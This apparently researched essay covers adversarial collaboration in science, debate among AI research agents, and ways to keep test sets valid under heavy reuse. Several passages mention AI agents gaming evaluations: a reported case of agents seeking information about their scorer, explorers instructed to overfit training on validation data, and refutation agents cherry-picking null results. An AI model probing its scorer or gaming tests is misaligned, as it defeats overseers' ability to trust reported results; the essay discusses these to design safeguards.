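The Cogitate Consortium ran a much stricter test of two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is the ability of a network to influence itself. Its proponents think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

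*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan two years before the final paper was published. Leaders of both theories helped to write the plan and agreed on what would count as a pass or a failure for each theory and how to interpret each outcome. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data.

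*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for rare targets. The team scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which shows where the brain is active, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which closely tracks when it is active. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. For the two scanning methods, the team tuned its analysis on a third of the usable data and ran the final version on the rest.

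| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a program read what the person sees? | Best at the back; adding the front doesn't help | The front carries this information too | It could tell faces from objects using either region, but could read which way a face was turned almost only at the back |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of the 655 at the front showed both responses as predicted |
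| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and specialised visual areas, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory; an exploratory measure found brief links, as GNWT predicts |

GNWT's most serious failure was that the electrodes detected no response in the prefrontal cortex when the image disappeared. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain this, because the electrodes detected such responses in visual areas, and the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same images appeared. IIT's main failure was the lack of lasting synchrony, but this is less certain because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

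The consortium declined to name a winner. The theorists on each side wrote their own interpretations alongside the paper, and proponents of global neuronal workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. They were at least willing to try again. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice, and its authors include proponents of both theories.

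The argument outside the consortium was harsher. In September 2023, after early results had attracted press coverage, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected that the experiments had tested side claims shared by other theories, rather than IIT as a whole. Ferrante and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly. They tested what each theory's supporters believe about the brain, so a supporter of IIT could give up the claim about synchrony and keep the mathematics. The same is true of GNWT, so this objection alone doesn't show that IIT is less scientific than its rival.

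### Why so few people change their minds

Kahneman first ran into this problem with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect, so he designed experiments to test her theory, and she agreed in advance that the results he expected would contradict it. He got those results, but within minutes she explained why they fitted her theory. When she designed a test of his theory, he explained away the results too. He remarked that scientists seem to get cleverer when they face an unwelcome result.

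He thought people do this in good faith. Before an experiment, researchers struggle to think of the extra assumption that would reconcile a theory with a result that seems to contradict it. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it.

It can even be reasonable to keep the theory. Suppose a theorist is 90% sure of a theory and 60% sure of an auxiliary assumption, for example that the effect will show up as synchrony at a certain frequency. If the prediction comes true only when both are right, it has a 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% chance. After it fails, the theorist's confidence in the theory should be:

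0.9 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.78

Confidence in the theory drops only a little, because the assumption is more likely to be what was wrong. If the theorist had been 95% sure of the assumption, confidence in the theory should have dropped to 0.9 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.855) ≈ 0.31. Rivals should therefore write down how sure they are of each assumption before the test, because afterwards they may be tempted to remember doubts they never had.

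This also helps explain why the income dispute was easier to settle. It was about the shape of a curve, which researchers can look for directly in data. The consciousness researchers needed a chain of assumptions to derive predictions about electrode recordings from their theories.

The consciousness project won no converts, but it produced precise predictions, and its functional MRI and magnetoencephalography data are now open to other researchers. Rivals can also narrow a dispute without ending it. Kahneman, who distrusted expert intuition, spent six or seven years working with Gary Klein, who admired it. They agreed on three conditions for trusting it but kept their different attitudes. Kahneman thought that other scientists eventually notice when a theory survives only by adding excuses, even if its author never does. That seems plausible, but none of these cases shows whether the field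 would have reached the same conclusions as quickly without the collaboration.

### Rival agents

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research system designed to get a similar benefit from debate. After an experiment, an "optimist", a "skeptic" and a "methodologist" discuss the results, and a fourth agent combines their views. This may expose weak claims, but the agents have no agreed test that could prove one of them wrong, so the outcome depends on which arguments the fourth agent accepts.

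At least two recent systems use experiments to settle disputes between theories. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) describes a system in which agents defend three theories of how people sort things into categories. The agents turn the theories into programs and propose experiments, and the system runs the one with the highest expected information gain, the amount by which it should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. If two equally likely theories both predict that 70% of people will answer yes, the answers can't show which is right. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, a single answer removes about half of the uncertainty on average.

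Chandramouli and colleagues tested the system on simulated answers from a known theory, making some of the answers random. When no answers were random, the system always identified the right theory. One of the three theories holds that people learn a simple rule and memorise the exceptions. Once more than 10% of answers were random, the system could no longer recover this theory and began to pick its rivals, which shows that an agreed test can also pick the wrong theory.

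*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that used human participants to study how people choose between two products rated by experts of differing accuracy. Two agents each defend a theory. In every round, each agent proposes an experiment that should favor its own theory, along with a measure for scoring it. A program simulates both theories and accepts the proposal if the measure clearly separates them. If no proposal passes, the system runs the last one anyway. AutoCog then recruits 25 people online for each experiment. An arbiter agent compares the results with both theories' predictions and decides which theory to revise or replace.

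After five rounds with numerical ratings, AutoCog arrived at a theory of diminishing returns, in which the difference between ratings of 0 and 1 matters more than the difference between 4 and 5. The theory's average squared error was 0.018, compared with 0.138 for the starting theories. According to the main text, neither starting theory took the size of a rating into account, which would make them easy to beat, but a later passage in the paper names a different starting pair.

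Jagadish and colleagues then preregistered a study with new participants. When the two products had equal advantages, one among low ratings and the other among high ratings, people chose the product with the advantage among low ratings 58% of the time. A theory without diminishing returns predicts 50%. Another predicted effect was 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 6.1), so the evidence for it is weak.

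The study also left one dispute open. AutoCog's other final theory, in which people only notice whether a rating passes a threshold, had the same average error as the winner. Jagadish and colleagues picked the winner after looking at plots of the predictions. Their follow-up compared the winner directly with three older theories, but not with the threshold theory, its closest rival.

The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote both sides' theories, designed the tests and acted as arbiter. The human data limited how far it could favour one theory, but all the agents could still overlook the same explanation. The two projects share three researchers, and neither tested a dispute about a research agent's own result.

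Two agents might disagree about why a language model answers maths questions 6 percentage points more accurately after training on a new dataset. One claims that the model has learned better methods, and the other that the dataset contained copies of the test questions. They agree to score the versions of the model from before and after the training on 10,000 newly generated questions. The first agent predicts a gain of at least 4 points and the second a gain of at most 1. They agree that a gain in between would not settle the dispute.

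The test assumes that the new questions are as hard as the old ones. The harness can check this first by giving both sets to the model as it was before the extra training. If the scores differ, the agents fix the questions before anyone sees how the model scores after that training. Neither agent can then blame a failed prediction on harder questions.

The arbiter should be a person or a different model that wrote neither explanation. The arbiter judges whether the test is fair before the harness runs it, and controls the data, as Kahneman's arbiter did. A program can then apply the agreed thresholds. The agents shouldn't revise their explanations together before the test, because the agents Gao and Xiao studied readily dropped their own measures after seeing highly rated reports.

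The rules also need to allow for both agents being wrong. In all three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations, both sides made predictions that failed. If the model improved only because it trained for longer, the first agent would win the test with the wrong explanation. A third agent could look for explanations like this before the test and add a comparison, such as training the model for equally long on the old dataset.

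Unlike Kahneman's rivals, the losing agent doesn't have to be convinced, because the harness can require the paper to report both predictions and the agreed interpretation of the result. If the agent then thinks of a new explanation, it can propose one more experiment, as Kahneman's procedure allows.

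## How can a test set stay valid through thousands of experiments?

A test on newly generated questions can settle one dispute between two agents, but a research agent may run thousands of experiments and rarely has new data for each. If it compares them all on the same test set, the best score will be too high even if the agent does nothing wrong.

Suppose an agent trains 1,000 models, each of which is truly 90% accurate, and scores them on the same 5,000 test items. Luck moves each score up or down, with a standard deviation of:

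√(0.9 × 0.1 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0042, or 0.42 percentage points

If the models make their errors independently, the highest of 1,000 scores will on average be about 3.24 standard deviations above the true value. The top score will therefore be about 91.4%, or 1.4 points too high. With 10,000 models, the excess would grow only to about 1.6 points. In practice the excess is usually smaller, because similar models make many of the same mistakes and their scores rise and fall together.

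### Why feedback makes the problem worse

This calculation assumes that the agent trains all its models before it sees any scores. With adaptive reuse, the agent can combine what it learns from many scores, and the error can grow much faster.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a simple attack on competition websites such as Kaggle, where participants submit predictions and the host scores them against hidden labels. Suppose each of 5,000 labels is decided by a coin toss, so nobody can predict them better than chance. A participant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, discards those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the rest for each item. The remaining lists average only about 50.6%, but the vote combines their small advantages and will score about 60% on the hidden labels, compared with about 52.3% for the best single list. On new items, both will be right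 half the time.

With 4,000 lists, the vote would reach about 69%, while the best single list would reach only 52.6%. For k submissions and n test items, the error from picking the best grows with √(log k / n), while the error from this attack grows with √(k / n).

An agent can produce this effect without attacking the test set on purpose. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a seemingly careful procedure. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier.

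The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. Checking each attribute against the holdout fills the classifier with attributes that happened to do well there, even though the check seems like a safeguard. The finished classifier's score on the same holdout is then no longer a fair measure of its accuracy.

### Thresholdout, a reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' solution is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout only by sending the program a query, such as the accuracy of a model. The program's owner chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. In this example T is 0.04 and B is 10:

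| Step | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draws a random number γ and sets a working threshold of T + γ | 0.040 + 0.003 = 0.043 |
| 2 | Receives a query, and refuses to answer if the budget is below 1 | The budget is 10, so it continues |
| 3 | Draws a second random number η and compares the gap between the training and holdout scores with T + γ + η | With η = −0.002, the limit is 0.041 |
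| 4 | If the gap is within the limit, returns the training score | Training 92.0%, holdout 90.5%: it returns 92.0% |
| 5 | If the gap is over the limit, returns the holdout score plus a third random number ξ, subtracts 1 from the budget and draws a new γ | Training 97.0%, holdout 90.0%, ξ = −0.002: it returns 89.8% and the budget falls to 9 |

The random numbers come from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is 2σ for γ, 4σ for η and σ for ξ.

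When the training score is about right, the analyst learns only that it is. The program reveals more about the holdout only when the model has overfitted, meaning that it does much better on the training data than on new data. Without the noise, an analyst could submit slightly different models until the answer switched from one type to the other, and work out the holdout score from that. The noise also makes the answers differentially private, which means that changing any single item in the holdout barely changes the probability of any answer. A model built from such answers can't depend much on the quirks of particular items.

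The guarantee covers m queries, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. Let aᵢ be the answer to query i and vᵢ the true value. Let Zᵢ be the number of queries so far whose training score was off by more than τ/2, where τ is the largest error the owner will accept. Then, for a chosen failure probability β:

P(for some i, Zᵢ < B and |aᵢ − vᵢ| ≥ τ) ≤ β

With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the analyst has overfitted B times. When B is small, the required holdout size is roughly proportional to B × ln(m/β) / τ², where m is the number of queries. Because m appears only inside the logarithm, overfitting, rather than querying, uses up the holdout.

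The guarantee is much less useful for holdout sets of realistic size. With the constants in the proof, keeping 1,000 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability takes about 7 million holdout items for each unit of budget. Dwork and colleagues don't intend people to use those settings directly. Their experiment used looser ones, and Thresholdout still kept the analyst from overfitting to the random data, though its reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points. When they added 20 attributes with a weak but real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

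Modern neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so the gap between training and holdout scores would exceed the threshold on nearly every query and use up the budget. The proof also holds with any other estimate in place of the training score, so an agent's harness could compare the holdout score with the score on an ordinary validation set.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own defence, the Ladder, aims to keep only the best score so far accurate, rather than every model's score. The host chooses a step size, say 0.01. If a new submission's error rate beats the previous best by more than one step, the Ladder releases the new error rate, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If the best error rate so far is 0.12, a submission with an error rate of 0.115 gets the reply 0.12, and one with 0.104 gets 0.10.

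The best error rate can fall by a full step at most about 100 times, so the participant learns from nearly every reply only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement. After k submissions, the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), so it grows with the logarithm of k, whereas in the attack on exact scores it grows with √k. No method can do better than about (log k / n)^(1/2).

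Blum and Hardt also built a version that sets its own step size by accepting an improvement only if it is larger than its standard error. They attacked it with random guesses on 4,000 hidden labels, and it stayed about as accurate as one would expect if somebody had picked the best of the guesses. They then ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo competition, and it gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle's exact scores. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants, but not that they needed it, because they had barely overfitted in that competition.

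Agents could weaken the Ladder by working in groups. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A developer who runs 100 copies of an agent, each with its own Ladder, would need about 100 times as many items if the copies can share results. Having all the copies submit to a single Ladder would require fewer items.

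### Why old benchmarks held up

The theory describes what can go wrong, and for years machine learning researchers did most of the things it warns against. They tuned models on the same public benchmarks and published whatever scored best. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much damage this had done. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years, and followed the original collection process as closely as they could. They then tested a decade's worth of models on them:

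| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, weakest in the comparison | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every model did worse on the new data. Such a drop can combine overfitting to the old test set, a difference in difficulty between the two sets, and chance. Chance accounts for about one point at most. If researchers had gradually overfitted to the old test set, newer models should have dropped more than older ones, because they came after more rounds of tuning. They dropped less, and the ranking of the models barely changed. On CIFAR-10, each point of progress on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one.

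Recht and colleagues attribute the drops to slightly harder images, since scores nearly returned to the original ImageNet levels when they used only the easiest images they had collected. Their comparison can't rule out a small amount of overfitting that affected all the models equally, but it is strong evidence against overfitting that builds up over time.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covered more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Participants could check their progress on a public ranking throughout each competition, but Kaggle based the final ranking on a separate test set that it used only once. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

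Test sets may stay valid partly because researchers tend to use them much as the Ladder would. Blum and Hardt note that someone who only checks whether a new model is clearly better than the last one learns very little about the test set. Kaggle also limits how often participants can submit, but an agent with unlimited access has no such restriction. Luo and colleagues' experiments with reversed test scores showed that at least two older systems used those scores to choose what to report. The findings about human researchers may therefore not apply to agents.

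### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested the hypothesis that reusing a test set does little harm when a successful strategy can be described in a few words. A choice of network, optimizer and batch size depends on very little information about the validation items, far less than a model that has memorised quirks of 5,000 of them.

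Agents make this testable because a new copy has no memory of earlier runs. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Opus in three roles. An explorer ran up to several hundred experiments and saw a validation score after each. Whenever it reached a new best score, a compressor read the explorer's records and described the strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or word fragments). A reproducer then had to build the model from this description and the training data, without seeing the explorer's code or any validation data.

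One 63-token description specified a type of image network, the width of its layers, the optimizer settings and the batch size, and told the reproducer not to use augmented images or change the learning rate during training. Bertran and colleagues counted a reproduction as successful if its validation result was at most 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms:

| Task | Validation examples | Successful reproductions from 32 tokens |
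|---|---|---|
| Predict income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Classify synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Judge the sentiment of text | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Classify CIFAR-10 images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| Classify ImageNet images | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| Train an image generator | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| Predict which chatbot answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Train a small language model | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |
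| Total | | 38 of 41 |

The 5% margin is generous. On the sentiment task, reproducers given a blank description averaged 91.1% on the holdout, within 5% of the 94.3% that an explorer reached in a later experiment. The same is true of the income task. Success on these two tasks therefore doesn't show that the description conveyed the strategy.

The language model gives better evidence. Its explorer had made about 30 changes to the default settings, and the results held up with descriptions as short as 16 tokens. At 8 tokens, the description no longer included the batch size and two other settings, and performance fell sharply.

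The explorers' validation and holdout scores also stayed close together on all eight tasks. This is not very surprising, because even the best-of-many calculation predicts an excess of only about one point with a few hundred models and at least 5,000 examples.

### How much can an agent learn from one bit?

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each new model had beaten the best one so far, which is a single bit of information. This is a stricter version of the Ladder, which also reveals a rounded score. On all eight tasks, these explorers did at least as well on the holdout as those that had seen exact scores, so they apparently didn't need the exact scores.

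One-bit replies also make it possible to calculate how far the validation score could be from the truth. Suppose the explorer may submit 50 models and must stop after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. By the seventh improvement, the explorer has learned from the validation data only which six of the other 49 models were improvements, out of 13,983,816 possible sets of six.

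If the training data and random seeds are fixed, each of these histories leads to one particular model, whatever the validation data contain. The explorer may adapt as cleverly as it likes, but its seventh model must be one of about 14 million that were already determined. Statisticians know how to allow for a fixed list of that length. With n validation examples, Nⱼ possible histories at improvement j and a permitted failure probability δⱼ, the largest likely error is:

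εⱼ = √(ln(2Nⱼ / δⱼ) / 2n)

Bertran and colleagues divide a total failure probability of 5% equally among the seven improvements, so δⱼ is 0.05/7 and 2/δⱼ is 280. With 5,000 examples:

- First improvement: √(ln(280) / 10,000) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points either way
- Seventh improvement: √(ln(280 × 13,983,816) / 10,000) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points either way

For comparison, an exact accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so 50 exact scores have 5,001⁵⁰ possible histories. The same formula gives a worst-case error of about 21 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Ordinary research rarely approaches that error, but an agent's developer can't rule it out in advance if the agent sees exact scores.

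For the five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues also calculated narrower limits of about 0.6 to 2.5 points, using the fact that scores vary less when accuracy is far from 50%. Validation and holdout scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, all within the limits. The calculation is valid only if the developer sets the numbers of models and improvements before the search begins.

### When agents were told to overfit

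If short descriptions work because good strategies are simple, the descriptions should fail when an agent has exploited the validation data. To test this, Bertran and colleagues let the explorers read the validation examples and told them their sole objective was to maximize the validation score. On some tasks, the researchers also made the validation set much smaller or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began to train on the validation data.

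Bertran and colleagues classed 38 of 102 new-best models as overfitted because their validation results were more than 10% better, in relative terms, than their holdout results. Reproducers then tried to match each model from a 128-token description. They fell short by more than 5% for all 38 overfitted models and for six of the other 64, so treating failure to reproduce as a sign of overfitting gave a false alarm rate of 9%.

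This was an easy test, because training on the validation data is a gross form of overfitting. Bertran and colleagues say they weren't trying to model subtler kinds. A one-point gain from choosing among thousands of similar models would be well within the 5% margin. The check could still be useful when no unused holdout is left, because it needs only the training data, the old validation set and a fresh agent.

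### Agents that improve themselves

Overfitting can also build up when an agent changes its own code or settings and keeps whatever raises its benchmark score. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied how often such changes are real improvements. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, repeatedly revised a program that classifies types of forest. In each of 200 rounds, it proposed up to eight changes, and a rule decided whether to keep one. The rules used the same 2,000 test examples in every round, and Sun and colleagues measured true improvement on 50,000 separate examples. They ran each rule 30 times:

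| Rule for keeping a change | Changes kept per run | Changes that didn't help, in all 30 runs | True gain in points | Gain overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of the eight if it raises the score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Search with a population of good programs | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Require p < 0.05 for each change | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Divide 0.05 by all 1,600 possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
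| REUSE, Sun and colleagues' method | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

The false improvements did little damage to the final program, since the first rule produced as large a gain as any other. They would matter more to a research agent that reports each change as a finding, because 20.7% of its findings would be wrong under the second rule.

REUSE tells the agent only which change it kept, if any. It compares two programs on the examples that just one of them gets right. If the new program is no better, it should win at most about half of these, so REUSE can calculate a p-value as if it were tossing a coin. The threshold for that p-value gets stricter as the search goes on. In round t, after r changes and with K proposals per round, each comparison may use up this much of the total error probability α:

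δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (r + 1)(r + 2) × C(t − 1, r) × K^(r + 1)]

C(t − 1, r) is the number of ways r changes could be distributed among the earlier rounds. Together with the powers of K, it counts every history the agent could have seen, much as Bertran and colleagues do. The first two factors keep the sum of δ over all rounds and histories below α. With α = 0.05 and eight proposals, δ is about 0.0016 in the first round but at most 0.000022 once REUSE has accepted a change.

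After the first accepted change, the fourth rule's constant threshold of 0.05/1,600 ≈ 0.000031 is more lenient than REUSE's, yet the table shows that the fourth rule kept fewer changes and gained much less. The formula alone can't explain this, so the two methods were probably testing different proposals.

The fourth rule also produced no false improvements, even though it doesn't correct for the agent adapting to earlier results. The experiment therefore shows that correcting for the number of tests matters, but not that the extra correction for adaptation made a difference. It also used only one dataset and one small model.

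### Who should hold a sealed test set?

All these methods depend on the agent having no access to the test data except through the program that answers its queries. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents under test had looked for information about their scorer, so a developer shouldn't rely on telling an agent not to look at the test data.

Kaggle withholds the test labels but gives participants the test items. That works less well with agents, because an agent could ask another language model to label the images or texts. It is safer to hide the items too and run the agent's finished code on them, as HEP-Ex-Bench does with its sealed datasets. Bertran and colleagues' harness did the same with its holdout, which it kept out of every agent's workspace and scored only after the run had ended. But the test items still leave the holder's computer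 if the agent's code calls a language model hosted by another company.

The holder also has to decide how often to score. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, a proposal by Lonkar (2026) tested so far only in a simulated trial, requires new test data for every candidate, collected after the candidate is frozen. The holder logs which candidate ran on which items and whether the agent saw the result. If the agent uses that result to change the candidate, the changed version needs new data. Shin's holdout of later growth figures also came after the search, but it was used only on the final script from each search.

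Testing each candidate on new data avoids the problems of reuse but requires the most data. By the formula Bertran and colleagues use, a single score on 5,000 unused items is accurate to within 1.9 points with 95% probability, so scoring 50 candidates this way would take 250,000 items. With one-bit replies and a limit of seven improvements, one set of about 30,000 items could handle 50 submissions and score the last improvement with the same accuracy. Reuse is therefore reasonable during the search, as long as the holder keeps a second set for one final score.

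These safeguards don't help if the language model saw the test items in training. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that a model that had memorised validation data could bypass both their one-bit replies and their short descriptions. They think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the explorers improved gradually and the reproducers did worse with very short descriptions. For ImageNet, they also made the agents train from scratch, since a pretrained network might have learned from the validation images. They accept that only data collected after the language model's training would settle the question.

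A test set that replaces a leaked one can be harder than the original. Recht and colleagues tried hard to match the original images and still ended up with a harder test. They suggest collecting twice as much data at the start, splitting it at random, and hiding one half for several years, which as far as they knew nobody had done for either benchmark. Both halves would be equally difficult apart from chance, so a model that did much better on the public half would have overfitted to it or seen it in training. Without a hidden half, researchers who switch to a new test set should also score the old baseline on it, so that they don't mistake harder questions for a worse model.

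## Which safeguards are worth their cost when agent labor is cheap?

New test data for every candidate model would be safe but expensive, while a second agent can rewrite an analysis for a few dollars. A check is worth doing when

P(error) × P(the check catches it) × loss avoided > labor + compute + delay

The loss counts only if nobody else would have caught the error in time. In *The Economics of Research Reproducibility* (Colliard, Hurlin and Pérignon, 2022), a wrong paper harms readers only if it passes the journal's check and no later replication exposes it.

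The people who do the work of checking are often not the ones harmed by the errors. For example, authors have to document their code, but readers suffer from the mistakes in it. Colliard and colleagues found that about 5% of papers shared code or data at one finance journal that encouraged it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that each reader who wants to verify a badly documented argument has to reconstruct it again. Researchers who consider only their own losses will therefore check too little.

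### A second implementation at human and agent prices

If the code behind a result has a 10% chance of containing an error that changes the conclusion, and a second implementation would expose 70% of such errors, then the second implementation has a 7% chance of exposing one. It is worth running if the error would cost more than about 14 times as much as the check.

Colliard and colleagues base their estimates of what human checking costs on a certification agency that two of them founded. The agency takes an average of 10 hours to rerun a paper's code, and access to a new dataset costs about $5,600. Writing new code takes longer. Brodeur et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, report that teams spent an average of 13 active days reanalysing a published paper. At a salary of $100,000 a year, or about $400 a day, that is $5,200 even if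 only one person worked each day. The 13 days include robustness checks, so a second implementation alone would probably cost less.

The best agent that Kohler and colleagues tested wrote new code for $7.54 a paper.

| Second analysis | Cost | Worth doing if the error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | $5,200 | $74,000 |
| Agent alone | $7.54 | $108 |
| Agent, plus two hours of a person's time | $107.54 | $1,500 |

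The last row is the realistic estimate for an agent, because someone has to find out why two results differ, and even repeated runs by the same agent often give different results. Kohler and colleagues had a language model explain the differences between the agents' results and the published ones. People who audited a sample of 53 differences confirmed 49 as meaningful, but they confirmed the model's explanation for only 33 of those 49.

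The most accurate agent used far more tokens than the others and made more than twice as many tool calls, so a developer who spends less on the agent may make it less likely to catch an error.

Drug companies pay for human quality control because their losses can be enormous. According to *ClinAgent*, a large late-stage trial needs 12 to 24 person-months of programming, and quality control adds 30% to 50%. That is roughly 4 to 12 more person-months, or $30,000 to $100,000 at the same salary. Academic trial units have less money and spend it selectively. *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (Gamble, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) found that 24 of 31 British units surveyed had a second person program analyses independently. Most of those 24 focused on the trial's primary outcome.

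### More tests and more false findings

Cheap labor also makes it easy to test hypotheses that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true. With 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a true effect), it finds 8 of the 10 true ones. With a 5% false-positive rate, it also mistakes about 50 of the 990 false ones for true.

| Search | True findings | False findings | Share that are false |
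|---|---|---|---|
| A person tests 20 hypotheses, 30% of them true | 4.8 | 0.7 | 13% |
| An agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, 1% of them true | 8 | 49.5 | 86% |
| The agent retests its findings on new data | 6.4 | 2.5 | 28% |
| The agent uses only the first data but requires p < 0.00005 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 5% |

Most of the agent's findings can be false if it tests weaker ideas because each test costs almost nothing. The number of tests alone doesn't cause this. If 30% of the agent's 1,000 hypotheses were true, only 13% of its findings would be false.

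A second implementation would remove hardly any of the 50 false findings, because the code is correct and the pattern really is in the data. A stricter threshold would remove nearly all of them, but also most of the true findings. Testing the findings on new data works much better, but agents can't produce new data cheaply.

### A standard of attempted refutation

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, April 2026) argues that data-analysis agents can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them. When an agent writes software, each failed test rules out a faulty program, but reanalysing a fixed dataset gives it no new evidence about the world, so further attempts mostly add plausible explanations.

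In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same American health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both had to make defensible choices. For each additional 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D, the first agent estimated a change of −0.045 points on a 27-point depression scale (95% confidence interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second estimated a change of +0.005 points (−0.050 to +0.060).

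Fa and Culjak call these conclusions conflicting, but the second interval contains the first estimate. The second agent chose an analysis too imprecise to detect such a small effect. The case still shows that an agent can make a finding disappear by adding noise.

One proposal is a "falsification-first standard" for claims that agents help produce without an experiment. Each claim would come with a record of serious attempts to disprove it, such as tests of other explanations. Journals would require a runnable analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to look for flaws in it. Readers should treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

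The best argument for this standard is that an agent can attempt a refutation with about as little effort as it took to produce the claim. Researchers used to skip such tests because they took time. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a system that designs a series of refutation tests while controlling the overall false-positive rate. It performed about as well as bioinformaticians with PhDs, in much less time. POPPER only analyses existing databases, though, and Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments as well.

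An agent assigned to refute a claim can also cheat in the opposite direction. Brodeur et al. warn that people who reanalyse papers may search for insignificant results and report only those. If an effect is real and each of 20 independent reanalyses has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. Real reanalyses overlap, which lowers this number, but an agent that reports only the misses could still discredit most true findings.

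The agent should therefore commit to its refutation tests in advance and report all of them. But in the project by Brodeur et al., nearly every team that wrote a plan departed from it, because they couldn't tell from the paper alone which reanalyses the data would allow. An agent should inspect the data files before it writes the plan.

The standard also undervalues existing data. Critics exposed the faulty Uzbek figures and Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet error without running an experiment. Nobody can randomly assign levels of public debt to countries, so calling every result from existing data a hypothesis would put careful and careless work in the same category.

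*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper by physicists, raises the more practical problem that as analyses become more complex, checking an agent's workflow can be as hard as writing it. A refutation is also an analysis, so someone has to check it too.

### When every reviewer misses the same errors

Adding AI reviewers seems like an easy way to catch more errors when agent labor is cheap. If five reviewers each miss 40% of errors, and their misses are independent, only about 1% of errors (0.4^5) get past all of them.

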